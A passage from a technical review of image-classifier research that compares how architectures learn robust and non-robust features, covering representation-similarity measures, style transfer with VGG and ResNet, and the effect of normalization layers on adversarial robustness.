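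ResNet-101-C, whose stem (its first layers) has three layers of 3×3 filters instead of one layer of 7×7 filters, falls outside the ResNet group. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, is grouped with Swin-T and several other transformers. Like Swin-T, it has a stem of 4×4 patches, and it uses the same normalization and activation function. These cases suggest that the stem matters, but other factors could also explain the groupings, because ResNet-101-C comes from a different code library than the ordinary ResNet-101, and ConvNeXt's designers used a training recipe close to Swin's.

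The study's 69 networks include no AlexNet, VGG or DenseNet, probably because of the accuracy limit, so the study is less informative about older networks. Depth and skip connections are not among the 13 components, so the regression can't estimate their effect.

Adversarial examples may also transfer between copies of an architecture because of the architecture itself, rather than features of the data. Hwang and colleagues cite earlier work on video classifiers whose stems, or first layers, made them most vulnerable at regular intervals, such as every fourth frame. Any network with that stem would be vulnerable at the same intervals, whatever it had learned from the videos.

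### Comparing activations

The usual way to compare what two networks have learned is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). Run the same images through both networks and record the activations in the layer before the output. Put them in two matrices, A and B, with one row per image and one column per neuron, and subtract each column's mean. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\|A^{\top}B\|_F^2}{\|A^{\top}A\|_F\,\|B^{\top}B\|_F}$$

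where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1, and is high when neurons in the two networks respond strongly to the same images.

Jones (2022), in *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, points out a flaw in CKA, which can rate two networks as similar even though they use different features. Suppose one network recognises cats by their ears and another by their tails. Most photographs that show ears also show tails, so the two networks respond to the same photographs and get a high CKA score.

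His remedy is image inversion, the procedure Ilyas and colleagues used to make their robustified images. For example, gradient descent changes a picture of a toucan until the tail network's activations match those for a photograph of a cat. The result is, ideally, a toucan with a cat's tail. The ear network does not detect a cat in it, and CKA between the two networks, measured on many such images, will be low.

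Jones compared nine architectures trained on ImageNet. Their average similarity, measured by CKA, was 0.67 on ordinary photographs but much lower on inverted ones. Jones, Springer, Kenyon and Moore then varied the robustness of the networks, and reported in *If you've trained one you've trained them all* (2022) that different architectures become more similar as they become more robust. A more robust network even becomes more similar to standard networks with other architectures. Jones and colleagues propose that robust networks tend towards one universal set of representations, whatever the architecture.

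Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, arrived at a closely related measure at the same time. They ask whether two images that look the same to one network also look the same to another. For a set of images X and a reference network m₁, they start from random noise and search for images X′ that produce nearly the same activations in m₁. They then compare the second network's activations on X and X′, and average the result over k repetitions:

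$$\mathrm{STIR}(m_2 \mid m_1) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{X'} \mathrm{CKA}\big(m_2(X),\, m_2(X')\big)$$

A score near 1 means that input changes that barely affect the reference network also barely affect the second network. The score depends on which network is the reference, because a network that is insensitive to almost every change will share another network's invariances, but the other network will not share all of its. The table gives their results for pairs of ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights, with an ℓ2 budget of 1 for adversarial training.

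| Reference network | Second network | CKA on ordinary images | Shared invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 0.97 | 0.56 to 0.61 |
| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 0.94 | 0.93 to 0.94 |
| Adversarially trained | Standard | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Standard | Adversarially trained | 0.54 | 0.41 |

Ordinary CKA rates the two standard networks as almost identical, yet they share far fewer invariances than the adversarially trained pair.

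Nanda and colleagues compared ResNet18, ResNet34, VGG16 and VGG19, training each from two random seeds with both standard and adversarial training. With standard training, the ResNets shared more invariances with one another than the VGGs did. With adversarial training, even a ResNet and a VGG shared invariances to a high degree. ResNet18 and ResNet34 were similar despite their different depths, so the architecture family seems to matter more than the number of layers. Nanda and colleagues associate the difference with skip connections, but comparing these four networks can't separate the effect of skip connections from that of other differences between ResNets and VGGs.

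The low sharing among standard VGGs suggests another possible explanation for the 2019 plot. VGG may have learned little from ResNet-50's perturbations because what a VGG learns depends more on the training run, rather than because VGGs as a group prefer different features.

Nanda and colleagues measured the convergence under adversarial training by averaging over images that were not chosen to expose differences between the networks. When they searched for images that the reference network represents the same way but the second network represents as differently as possible, the shared invariance of two adversarially trained ResNet-18s fell from over 0.93 to below 0.10.

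### Which parts of the convergence claim survive

*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) tested the claim of Jones and his colleagues on more datasets and with more measures. It compared up to seven convolutional architectures, including VGG-16, DenseNet-161 and several ResNets. The ℓ2 training budgets ranged from 0 to 3 on ImageNet and a 100-class subset of it, and from 0 to 1 on CIFAR-10. Besides CKA, it used three measures of similarity. One aligns the two networks' activations by rotation, another counts how many of each image's nearest neighbours are the same in both networks, and the last compares the overall shape of the two sets of activations.

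| Comparison between architectures | As robustness increases |
|---|---|
| Activations on ordinary images, ImageNet | More similar on all four measures |
| Activations on ordinary images, 100-class subset and CIFAR-10 | No consistent trend; only the nearest-neighbour measure rises significantly |
| Activations on inverted images, all three datasets | More similar |
| Predictions on inverted images, ImageNet and CIFAR-10 | More agreement |
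| Predictions on ordinary images | Less agreement |

The original result on ImageNet and the one for inverted images therefore hold up, but the broader claim that robust networks become interchangeable does not.

The fall in agreement on ordinary images is partly due to lower accuracy, since networks that make more mistakes have more ways to disagree. A ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet falls from 75.8% with standard training to 62.8% at a budget of 3. Klabunde and colleagues calculated the range of agreement possible at each level of accuracy. Robust networks agree much less than the maximum, but their agreement relative to that range rises with robustness. The fall in agreement is therefore weaker evidence against convergence than it first appears.

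Klabunde and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the last layer. They removed it from the most robust ImageNet networks and trained a new one on the activations below it. The networks with new last layers agreed more often than the original robust networks or the standard ones, except for a cluster of pairs involving ResNet-18. Different architectures can therefore have similar representations and still make different predictions from them.

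I think the missing trend on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence against convergence, because the networks differ so much in accuracy. Under standard training, accuracy ranges from 81.5% for a ResNeXt-50 to 94.2% for DenseNet-161, more than three times the gap that Hwang and colleagues allowed. At a budget of 1, it ranges from 57.5% to 86.1%. Poor training of some networks could hide a real convergence. The 100-class networks are closer in accuracy, but there are only four architectures, which give six pairs at each budget.

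### Non-robust features as fragments of meaningful patterns

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) suggests that many non-robust features are small pieces of meaningful patterns. This could explain why standard networks differ in what they learn while robust ones learn much the same things. The shape of a whole dog is a robust feature. The texture of its nose also predicts "dog", but a small perturbation can change it. One dog contains many such fragments, so two architectures could learn different fragments of the same animal. Springer and colleagues call these non-robust features "entangled" with robust ones, and contrast them with dataset artefacts unrelated to the objects shown.

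To test this, they trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 images relabelled as in the 2019 experiment, so that only non-robust features would help on ordinary images. They then tested these networks on robustified images, in which only the features of an adversarially trained network should predict the label. If non-robust features were unrelated to robust ones, a network trained on random labels should do no better than guessing (10%). A network trained on permuted labels should do worse, because it has also learned to associate robust features with the wrong class.

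| Training images | Ordinary test images | Matched to a standard network | Matched to a robust network, budget 1/16 | Budget 1/2 | Budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.1% | 58.3% | 79.9% | 69.2% | 56.3% |
| Perturbed, random labels | 46.8% | 38.8% | 23.3% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
| Perturbed, permuted labels | 21.9% | 31.8% | 11.1% | 14.3% | 13.2% |

The random-label network scored well above chance on the images matched to robust networks, but the leakage of robust features that Goh measured could explain this. Permuted labels avoid that problem, and the network trained on them scored only one to four percentage points above chance. This is still evidence for entanglement, since without it the expected score is below 10%. The result is clearer on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where the permuted-label network scored 21.8% to 24.4% on images matched to robust networks, compared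 with 11.1% for guessing.

The tests at small budgets are less convincing than those at budgets of 1/2 and 1, because a feature that survives perturbations of 1/16 may not survive perturbations of 1/2. The same feature can therefore count as robust when making the test images and non-robust when making the training images.

In the first row of the table, a standard ResNet-50 labelled 58.3% of the images correctly when they contained the features of another standard ResNet-50, but 79.9% when they contained those of a slightly robust one. Slightly robust features are apparently easier for other networks to recognise. Springer and colleagues predicted that attacks on those features would also transfer better, and tested this on standard networks of other designs, including VGG, DenseNet and Inception. Targeted attacks made on a standard ResNet-50 largely failed, while those made on a ResNet-50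 with a training budget of about 1/16 succeeded far more often.

### Where the differences between architectures could lie

Adversarial training discourages the use of non-robust features. If it also removes most of the difference between architectures, then that difference probably lay largely in their non-robust features. This would mean that architectures learn much the same robust patterns from a dataset, while each standard network also learns non-robust ones that depend on its design. The scores of Nanda and colleagues fit this explanation. Images that a robust network represents similarly also have fairly similar representations in a standard network (0.51), but the reverse holds less well (0.41), as one would expect if the standard network responds to other patterns as well as the robust ones. The explanation does not address how many non-robust features an architecture learns.

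Image inversion itself could produce some of the apparent convergence. A tiny change to an image is enough to alter a standard network's activations, so its inverted images look almost exactly like the pictures they started from, as examples from Klabunde and colleagues show. A second network therefore still responds to the starting picture. Altering a robust network's activations requires a visible change, which almost any good classifier will detect. Similarity on inverted images would then rise with robustness even if the features the networks use on ordinary photographs did not change. Low similarity between standard networks on this measure is also close to a failed attack transfer, so it is not independent evidence that they differ. The results on ordinary images do not have this problem, but only those from ImageNet show a consistent rise.

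Adversarial training also removes sensitivities that carry no information about the label, like the term u in the earlier example, and standard architectures might differ mainly in these. However, Hwang and colleagues found that when attacks transfer less between two networks, averaging the networks' outputs removes more errors on ordinary images, though the correlation is modest (−0.32 over 2,346 pairs). Differences in uninformative sensitivities would not have that effect, so some of the difference between architectures probably involves features that matter on ordinary images.

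Another possibility is that networks become alike because they share a training procedure. Nanda and colleagues trained ResNet-18s with ordinary adversarial training and two variants, TRADES and MART, which use different loss functions. The three networks had similar clean and robust accuracy, but shared invariance between methods was generally around 0.5, compared with over 0.9 between two networks trained by the same method. If robustness alone made networks alike, the choice of method should have mattered much less.

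Robust networks may be more alike than standard networks simply because they learn fewer features. Their lower accuracy on clean images suggests that they lack some useful features, and networks with fewer features have fewer ways to differ, whether the missing features are robust or non-robust. One could test this by comparing them with standard networks whose accuracy has been lowered to the same level in another way, such as by training on fewer images. If those networks also became more alike, the similarity among robust networks would be weak evidence about non-robust features in particular.

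## VGG and ResNet in style transfer

Nakano tried to explain why VGG works so well in style transfer by suggesting that it captures fewer non-robust features than other architectures. Style transfer also offers a way to test this suggestion without using ResNet-50's perturbations.

### How style transfer uses a classifier

Neural style transfer redraws one picture, the content image, in the style of another. Given a photograph of a street and a painting by Van Gogh, it produces the same street with the painting's colours, textures and brush strokes. The original method, which Gatys, Ecker and Bethge introduced in 2015, relies on a network that has already learned to classify photographs. The network's weights stay fixed, and gradient descent changes the pixels of the output image x to reduce a weighted sum of two losses:

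$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{content}}(x) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{style}}(x)$$

Let F(x) be the matrix of one layer's activations, with a row for each feature map and a column for each position in the image. The content loss compares these activations with those for the content image x_c, position by position:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{content}}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\|F(x) - F(x_c)\right\|^2$$

The style loss compares Gram matrices, which record how strongly each pair of feature maps, i and j, responds in the same places:

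$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

If one map responds to yellow and another to curved strokes, their entry is large for a painting full of curved yellow strokes. The sum runs over all positions k, so it doesn't matter where in the painting the strokes are. As Du (2020) points out in *How Much Deep Learning does Neural Style Transfer Really Need?*, shuffling the positions leaves the matrix unchanged. For a style image x_s, and layers with D_l feature maps and M_l positions, the style loss is

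$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{style}}(x) = \sum_l \frac{1}{4D_l^2M_l^2}\left\|G^l(x) - G^l(x_s)\right\|^2$$

*Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer* (Wang, Li and Vasconcelos, 2021) reports much worse results from ResNet, Inception and DenseNet than from VGG, although one would expect a better classifier to give better results. The ResNet-50 transferred mostly simple colour patterns and left the picture noisy.

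### Nakano's experiment

Nakano reasoned that the output can look right to people only if the features the program matches make sense to people. If a layer responds strongly to faint, non-robust patterns, gradient descent can match the painting's Gram matrices by adding those patterns, and the output will look little like the painting. If this is right, VGG would work well because it has learned fewer non-robust features.

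He found a hint of this in earlier work by Mordvintsev and colleagues, who got style transfer to work with other architectures. They optimized the image's frequencies instead of its pixels, and shifted, rotated and rescaled the image before each pass through the network. These changes could destroy faint patterns but leave larger shapes recognisable, which would force gradient descent to use robust features.

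To test the idea, Nakano compared a ResNet-50 with standard training, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and a VGG-19 with standard training. The two ResNets differed only in their weights. Because the best settings vary between networks, he tried a small grid of settings for each image and picked each network's best output by eye.

The adversarially trained ResNet-50 produced far better pictures than the standard one, and at first glance they were as good as VGG-19's. Architecture alone therefore can't explain the standard ResNet-50's failure. Nakano judged the pictures himself, but *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) reports a similar improvement in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10.

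*Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis* (Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect in AlexNet, using a different style-transfer method and 7,500 pairs of images. The researchers scored each output by its style loss in a VGG-19. Adversarial training lowered AlexNet's loss from 1.694 to 1.186, slightly below the 1.223 that the same method reached with VGG-19. Part of the gain may be specific to the method, which trains a second network to turn activations back into images. The researchers found this easier when the activations came from adversarially trained networks.

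On closer inspection, the pictures from Nakano's adversarially trained ResNet-50 were slightly noisier than VGG's and contained artifacts, which became more obvious when the optimization started from random noise instead of the content image. He suggested that the artifacts might come from convolutions whose kernel size is not a multiple of their stride, such as ResNet-50's first layer (7×7 kernels, stride 2). These can produce checkerboard patterns. Another possible cause was max pooling, which he had replaced with average pooling in VGG-19 but not in the ResNets. He thought the artifacts were probably separate from the problem that adversarial training solves.

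Nakano doubted that he had explained VGG's success. If robustness were the reason, VGG should be clearly more robust than other architectures, but the papers he knew of found it only slightly more robust than ResNet. They also found AlexNet more robust than VGG, although AlexNet was not known to work well for style transfer. Adversarial training might fix or hide the problem in ResNet even if VGG avoids it for another reason.

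### The robustness of early layers

Ilyas and colleagues answered the AlexNet objection in their reply to Nakano. Style transfer worked with AlexNet when they used its first four convolutional layers, though the images had checkerboard patterns. The kernel size of AlexNet's first layer is not a multiple of its stride either, so the patterns fit the first explanation of the artifacts. They don't rule out the other explanation, because AlexNet also uses max pooling.

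They then computed the two losses with different networks. A standard ResNet-50 worked well for the content loss, but the choice of network for the style loss made a large difference. Du later found that dropping the content loss has no visible effect if the optimization starts from the content image. ResNet's problem therefore lies mainly in the style loss.

Because the style loss usually depends on a network's early layers, Ilyas and colleagues suggested that the robustness of those layers might matter more than the robustness of the final prediction. They measured the robustness of a layer f as

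$$R(f) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} \|f(x) - f(x+\delta)\|\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\big[\|f(x) - f(z)\|\big]}$$

where x and z are images drawn at random, δ is a small perturbation and the bars denote Euclidean length. The numerator is the average amount by which the worst small perturbation moves the layer's output. The denominator is the average distance between the outputs for two different images. A lower ratio means a more robust layer. The following made-up numbers show why the denominator is needed.

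| Layer | Worst shift for three images | Average shift | Average distance between images | R(f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4, 5, 6 | 5 | 50 | 0.1 |
| Q | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |

A perturbation moves Q's output less than the other layer's, but the shift is half the distance between Q's outputs for two unrelated images, so Q is the less robust layer.

By this measure, the first few layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet were almost as robust as those of the adversarially trained ResNet-50. Ilyas and colleagues also tried style transfer with one layer at a time. It worked with the early layers of VGG and AlexNet but failed with their later, less robust layers. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 was robust throughout, and even its last layer transferred some style. This shows that VGG's later layers don't fail just because of their position in the network.

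However, the style layers are at different depths in the two networks. The earliest layer in Nakano's style loss for ResNet-50 comes after ten convolutions, whereas four of the five layers he used in VGG-19 come after nine or fewer. Wang and colleagues added an earlier ResNet layer to make the comparison fairer, but ResNet still did badly.

The reply strengthens the link between robustness and style transfer, but it weakens the link between style transfer and the number of non-robust features that VGG has learned. R(f) does not use labels, so sensitivity to a pattern that does not predict the label raises it as much as a non-robust feature does. VGG's later layers are also not robust, and they could amplify a small change that a faint pattern causes in the early layers. VGG could therefore rely heavily on non-robust features to classify images and still have early layers that suit style transfer.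 VGG's position in the 2019 plot depends on its final predictions, which the robustness of its early layers does not explain.

### Skip connections and dominant activations

Wang and colleagues proposed that skip connections are the cause instead. They changed the design of a ResNet-50 step by step, using random weights so that training could not affect the result.

| Network | Design | Style transfer with random weights |
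|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Unchanged | Fails |
| NoResNet | ResNet-50 without skip connections | Much closer to VGG than to ResNet-50 |
| Pseudo-VGG | NoResNet with a 3×3 first layer, simpler blocks and max pooling between stages | Closer still to VGG |
| Pseudo-ResVGG | Pseudo-VGG with skip connections put back | Fails, with the worst pictures of all |

Wang and colleagues judged these results by eye, but removing skip connections and putting them back had large and opposite effects. In the supplement, they made the reverse changes to VGG and found that adding skip connections mattered much more than adding batch normalization, a 7×7 first layer or 1×1 convolutions. For depth and width, they relied on Du, who found that style transfer works to some extent without stacked layers and that adding filters soon stops helping.

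Their explanation is that skip connections let a few activations grow until they dominate the rest. In a ResNet, each block adds a residual r to its input h and passes the sum through a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero:

$$h_l = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_{l-1} + r_l)$$

A residual block's input comes from an earlier ReLU, so it is never negative, and any positive residual makes it larger. If an activation starts at 4 and the next three residuals are +2, −1 and +3, it becomes 6, then 5, then 8. Without the skip connections, the same block outputs would give 2, 0 and 3 after the ReLU. Only a large negative residual can remove a peak, and Wang and colleagues suggest that producing one tends to create new peaks in other channels. They call this "whack-a-mole" and illustrate it by following ten activations through the layers for one style image.

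To measure how evenly a layer's N activations are spread, they turn the activations a₁, …, a_N into probabilities with the softmax function and compute the normalized entropy:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}, \qquad H = -\frac{1}{\log N}\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

The entropy H is 1 when all activations are equal and close to 0 when one dominates. It is also computed for the entries of the Gram matrix. In random networks with skip connections, the largest activation grew and the entropy fell from one stage to the next. Without skip connections, the entropy stayed high.

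Dominant activations harm style transfer because the style loss squares each error. If a painting's Gram matrix has one entry of 100 and many entries of 1, a 10% error in the large entry adds 100 to the loss. Setting a hundred of the small entries to zero adds the same amount. Gradient descent therefore mainly reproduces a few dominant patterns and matches the rest of the style poorly.

### Smoothing the activations

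Wang and colleagues propose a remedy that leaves the network unchanged. Before computing the losses, they replace every activation with its softmax value p_i, which shrinks the peaks relative to the other activations. To measure the effect, they computed the style loss of the finished pictures in an ordinary pre-trained VGG, averaged over 100 combinations of content and style. They acknowledge that this measure favours VGG somewhat.

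| Network | Trained | Trained, smoothed | Random | Random, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 25,000 | 24,000 | 39,000 | 37,000 |
| ResNet | 38,000 | 23,000 | 1,800,000 | 34,000 |
| Wide ResNet | 38,000 | 26,000 | 1,300,000 | 63,000 |
| Inception-v3 | 63,000 | 40,000 | 1,300,000 | 79,000 |

Smoothing helped every network but made little difference to VGG, whose activations were already fairly even. Paid online workers chose the smoothed version of a trained ResNet over the original as the closer match to the style image in 83.0% of comparisons. They also chose the smoothed ResNet over the ordinary VGG in 66.7% of comparisons.

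Inception-v3 is a problem for this explanation. Wang and colleagues group it with networks that use shortcut connections, but its modules stack feature maps instead of adding the input to the output, so the argument about growing sums doesn't directly apply. Yet with random weights, Inception-v3 fails about as badly as a Wide ResNet. Something other than ordinary skip connections must also be able to ruin style transfer.

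It is also unclear whether smoothing works by removing peaks. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Artistic Neural Style Transfer Algorithms with Activation Smoothing*, found that multiplying ResNet's activations by 0.001 works about as well as softmax, and Wang and colleagues had also noticed that small constants work. But multiplying by a constant leaves a peak as dominant as before. It raises the entropy, H, only because H depends on the overall size of the activations. For four activations of 1, 1, 1 and 10, H is about 0.003. Dividing them all by ten raises H to 0.93, although the largest is still ten times the others.

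If the program scales every layer used in the losses by 0.001, the style loss shrinks by a factor of 10¹² and the content loss by a factor of 10⁶. This is the same as ordinary style transfer with different weights on the two losses. Li, Cao and colleagues gave the style loss a weight of 10¹², which exactly offsets the reduction in that loss. Some of the benefit of smoothing may therefore come from better settings. Nakano tried several settings for each network, and his standard ResNet-50 still did badly, but his search was small.

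### Style transfer with random weights

Wang and colleagues use the results from random networks to argue that robustness in style transfer comes from the architecture rather than the training. Earlier, Gatys and colleagues had tried to generate textures with a random VGG and got only noise. *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (He, Wang and Hopcroft, 2016) succeeded with random weights by rescaling each layer's contribution to the loss. However, its method sampled several sets of random weights for each layer and kept the set that best reconstructed a reference image, which Du regards as a weak form of training.

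Du therefore tested a VGG-19 with random weights. Weights drawn uniformly from between −0.1 and 0.1 worked almost as well as trained ones, though the quality depended on the range. Weights set at random to either +0.1 or −0.1 worked about as well. Taking the signs from the trained weights, by comparing each weight with its layer's mean, gave visibly better pictures than choosing them at random, so training does contribute something.

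A network with random weights has not learned any features from labels, robust or non-robust. Since the random ResNet still fails, learned non-robust features cannot be the only reason ResNets do badly. The random VGG's success is less of a problem for Nakano's explanation, because a network that has learned no non-robust features should do well if such features interfere with style transfer. But that success also means that VGG's advantage need not come from having learned better features than ResNet.

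Results from random networks may apply less to trained ones than Wang and colleagues suggest. The random ResNet's style loss was 46 times the random VGG's, but the trained ResNet's was only 1.5 times the trained VGG's. Training removes most of the difference, and the rest could have another cause, such as non-robust features. Repeating the step-by-step changes on trained networks would test more directly why a trained ResNet does worse than a trained VGG.

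### How far each explanation goes

Skip connections can't be the whole explanation either, because Nakano's adversarially trained ResNet-50 worked well with all of them in place. Adversarial training also improved AlexNet, which has no skip connections. The two explanations may describe parts of the same process. Skip connections could make a layer more sensitive to small changes, or adversarial training could spread the activations more evenly. Measuring R(f) in a ResNet without skip connections would test the first possibility, and measuring the entropy of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 would test the second.

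Even if sensitivity turns out to be the common cause, style transfer would be poor evidence of how many non-robust features VGG learns. Gradient descent can exploit any pattern that changes a layer's activations, whether or not the pattern predicts a label. A sensitivity like the term u in the earlier example, which carries no information about the class, could degrade the generated image as easily as a non-robust feature could.

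Nakano's idea that VGG's features make more sense to people can also be tested separately. *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues, 2022) uses a dataset of human judgements about which of two distorted image patches is closer to the original, and scores networks by how well the distances between their activations agree with those judgements. Guessing scores 50, and the highest possible score is 73.9 because the human judges sometimes disagree with each other.

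Removing skip connections raised the entropy of ResNets at every trainable depth, up to 50 layers, but did not improve the scores. Across ordinary ResNets of different depths, entropy and score were almost unrelated. These results suggest that a network can become better at style transfer without its features becoming closer to human perception. They don't refute Wang and colleagues, since small distortions are not the same as artistic style.

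VGG did not stand out on this test, scoring 67.0 compared with 68.9 for AlexNet and 68.2 for a ResNet-50. The comparison with ResNet-50 is uneven because VGG's score comes from earlier work, while Kumar and colleagues trained their ResNets on small images, which raises the score. Among those ResNets, the score fell from 69.1 with 6 layers to 67.6 with 200. Depth itself may not be responsible, because stopping the 200-layer network's training early, when it was much less accurate, raised its score to 69.5.

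## Normalization layers and the shift towards non-robust features

Normalization layers are easier to isolate than depth or pooling because researchers can remove them and leave the rest of a network almost unchanged. Batch normalization layers also typically hold less than 0.2% of a network's trainable parameters, according to *BatchNorm Layers have an Outsized Effect on Adversarial Robustness* (Vlaar, 2025).

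For each activation h in a channel (one feature map), a batch normalization layer computes

$$\tilde{h} = \gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+c}}+\beta$$

Here μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance over the current training batch, c is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are numbers the network learns. During testing, the layer uses running averages of μ and σ² from training, so the output for one image doesn't depend on the other images in the batch.

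This rescaling could help a network use faint patterns. Suppose one channel responds to bold shapes and has a standard deviation of 5, while another responds to a faint texture and has a standard deviation of 0.1. Dividing each channel by its σ gives both a standard deviation of 1. If a perturbation moves each original activation by 0.1, the rescaled activation moves by 0.02 in the shape channel and by 1 in the texture channel. Later layers can now use the faint channel as easily as the strong one, but an attacker can too. The amplification is the same whether or not the faint pattern predicts the label, so a loss of robust accuracy does not by itself show that the network has learned more non-robust features.

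### Removing batch normalization

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, trained networks with and without batch normalization and attacked both with 20-step PGD. They mostly used VGG because its original design has no batch normalization, whereas ResNet's is more closely tied to it. For a Wide ResNet they used Fixup, an initialization method that lets deep residual networks train with little or no normalization. Their Fixup network kept one batch normalization layer, just before the classifier.

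| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy, without / with | PGD ℓ∞, without / with | PGD ℓ2, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-8, SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 92.6% / 94.5% | 27.1% / 10% | 22.0% / 1.6% |
| VGG-8, CIFAR-10 | 87.9% / 88.7% | 52.9% / 35.7% | 65.6% / 59.7% |
| Wide ResNet-28, CIFAR-10 | 94.6% / 95.9% | 20.3% / 14.9% | 9.4% / 8.3% |

Batch normalization raised clean accuracy slightly and lowered robust accuracy in every case, though by widely varying amounts. The drop was smallest for the Wide ResNet, the only one of the three architectures with skip connections. VGGs with 8, 11 and 13 layers each lost 10 to 15 points under the ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10. Under attack on ImageNet, pretrained VGGs with batch normalization had top-5 accuracy 8.5 to 11 points lower than those without it, and top-1 accuracy 2.4 to 4.2 points lower.

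Galloway and colleagues offer two arguments for why this happens. First, normalization gives every neuron the same mean and variance at the start of training, which discards the information those quantities carried about how far apart two inputs are. In a toy example with two classes of points in a plane, a deep linear network with batch normalization and random weights mixed the classes together by its 14th layer, while one without normalization kept them apart at any depth. Second, they cite a theoretical result that gradients in batch-normalized networks grow exponentially with depth.

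Depth cannot be the whole explanation, because a single batch normalization layer greatly reduced the robustness of a small, fully connected network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Clean accuracy was about 98% with or without the layer, but adding it lowered accuracy under attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 from 66.7% to 22.9%. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, made both versions more robust but did not close the gap. With weight decay, accuracy under attack on enlarged digits was 87.9% without batch normalization and 66.2% with it.

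The experiments therefore support the causal claim in the paper's title, at least for these networks and training settings, but the mechanism is less certain. Non-robust features do not appear in either argument, although Galloway and colleagues suggest that batch normalization may increase a network's reliance on superficial textures.

### Batch, instance, layer and group normalization

In *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (2020, revised 2021), Benz, Zhang and Kweon conjecture that batch normalization shifts a network towards relying on non-robust features rather than robust ones.

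If rescaling activations is responsible, other normalization layers should have the same effect. Instance normalization computes a separate mean and variance for each channel of each image. Layer normalization computes them across all channels of an image, and group normalization computes them within groups of channels. None of the three uses other images in the batch. The table shows clean accuracy followed by accuracy under 20-step PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25.

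| Normalization | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.15% / 29.24% | 91.89% / 34.02% | 71.60% / 28.00% |
| Batch | 95.60% / 9.15% | 93.70% / 28.61% | 76.54% / 19.50% |
| Instance | 93.40% / 10.80% | 90.73% / 13.44% | 67.97% / 13.65% |
| Layer | 90.37% / 7.24% | 92.51% / 28.92% | 71.08% / 17.38% |
| Group | 92.61% / 6.43% | 92.83% / 26.73% | 74.69% / 20.34% |

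Every kind of normalization lowered robust accuracy. In four of the twelve comparisons it also lowered clean accuracy, so a gain in clean accuracy can't explain every loss of robustness. These four cases fit better with a change in the mix of features than with normalization just adding non-robust ones, since extra useful features should raise clean accuracy. Benz and colleagues suggest that instance normalization discards information about an image's style, such as its colours, which is probably robust. They don't offer a similar reason for layer normalization.

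Benz and colleagues also compared VGG-16s on images with ordinary damage. The network without normalization did better on noisy images, while those with normalization did better on images with fog or altered contrast. They argue that noise mainly destroys non-robust features, while fog and contrast changes mainly destroy robust ones. Galloway and colleagues found the same pattern for noise in all three networks they tested. Their results for contrast were mixed. Batch normalization raised a Wide ResNet's accuracy by 4.9 points but lowered a VGG-8's by 4.4.

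### What local input gradient similarity measures

A network's robust accuracy depends on how much it has learned as well as on how robust its features are. An untrained network has low robust accuracy simply because it gets most images wrong. Benz and colleagues wanted to measure the robustness of the features separately, and proposed local input gradient similarity (LIGS) for this purpose:

$$\mathrm{LIGS} = \mathbb{E}\big[\cos\angle\big(d(x),\,d(x+\nu)\big)\big], \qquad \cos\angle(a,b) = \frac{a^{\top}b}{\|a\|_2\,\|b\|_2}$$

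Here d(x) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of an image x, ν is a small random change to the image, and the average is over images and changes. LIGS is 1 if the gradient points in the same direction at x and x + ν, and 0 if the two directions are on average unrelated. Benz and colleagues usually drew ν from Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. On a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values between 0 and 1, this noise has an ℓ2 length of about 0.55, close to the attack budgets common in this research.

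Benz and colleagues found that during standard training, networks with batch, instance, layer or group normalization had lower LIGS than networks without normalization. The choice of ν did not change this ranking for batch normalization. Most other design choices they tried, including depth and width, had little effect on LIGS.

LIGS is based on the assumption that a network whose loss is nearly linear around each image has mostly robust features. Earlier theory and experiments support a link between local linearity and robustness. Benz and colleagues also found that rewarding high LIGS during training greatly raised robust accuracy and had little effect on clean accuracy.

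The link fails for linear classifiers, however. With two classes, the gradient of a linear classifier's loss is always a multiple of its weight vector, so LIGS is 1 whatever the weights are. A linear classifier that adds the fragile feature B to the robust feature A, as in the table near the start, would get a perfect score. LIGS also does not depend on whether a pattern predicts the label, so a sharply curved but uninformative term like u could lower it. LIGS measures how curved the loss is, so a low value is only indirect evidence of non-robust features.

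The curvature explains why batch normalization falsely appears to make networks more robust under the one-step fast gradient sign method at 4/255. With batch normalization, a VGG-16's accuracy under this attack rises from about 23% to 51%, and a ResNet-50's from about 28% to 38%. The attack follows the gradient at the original image, and in a network with low LIGS that gradient soon stops pointing in a harmful direction. PGD avoids this problem by recomputing the gradient at every step.

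### Training on non-robust features alone

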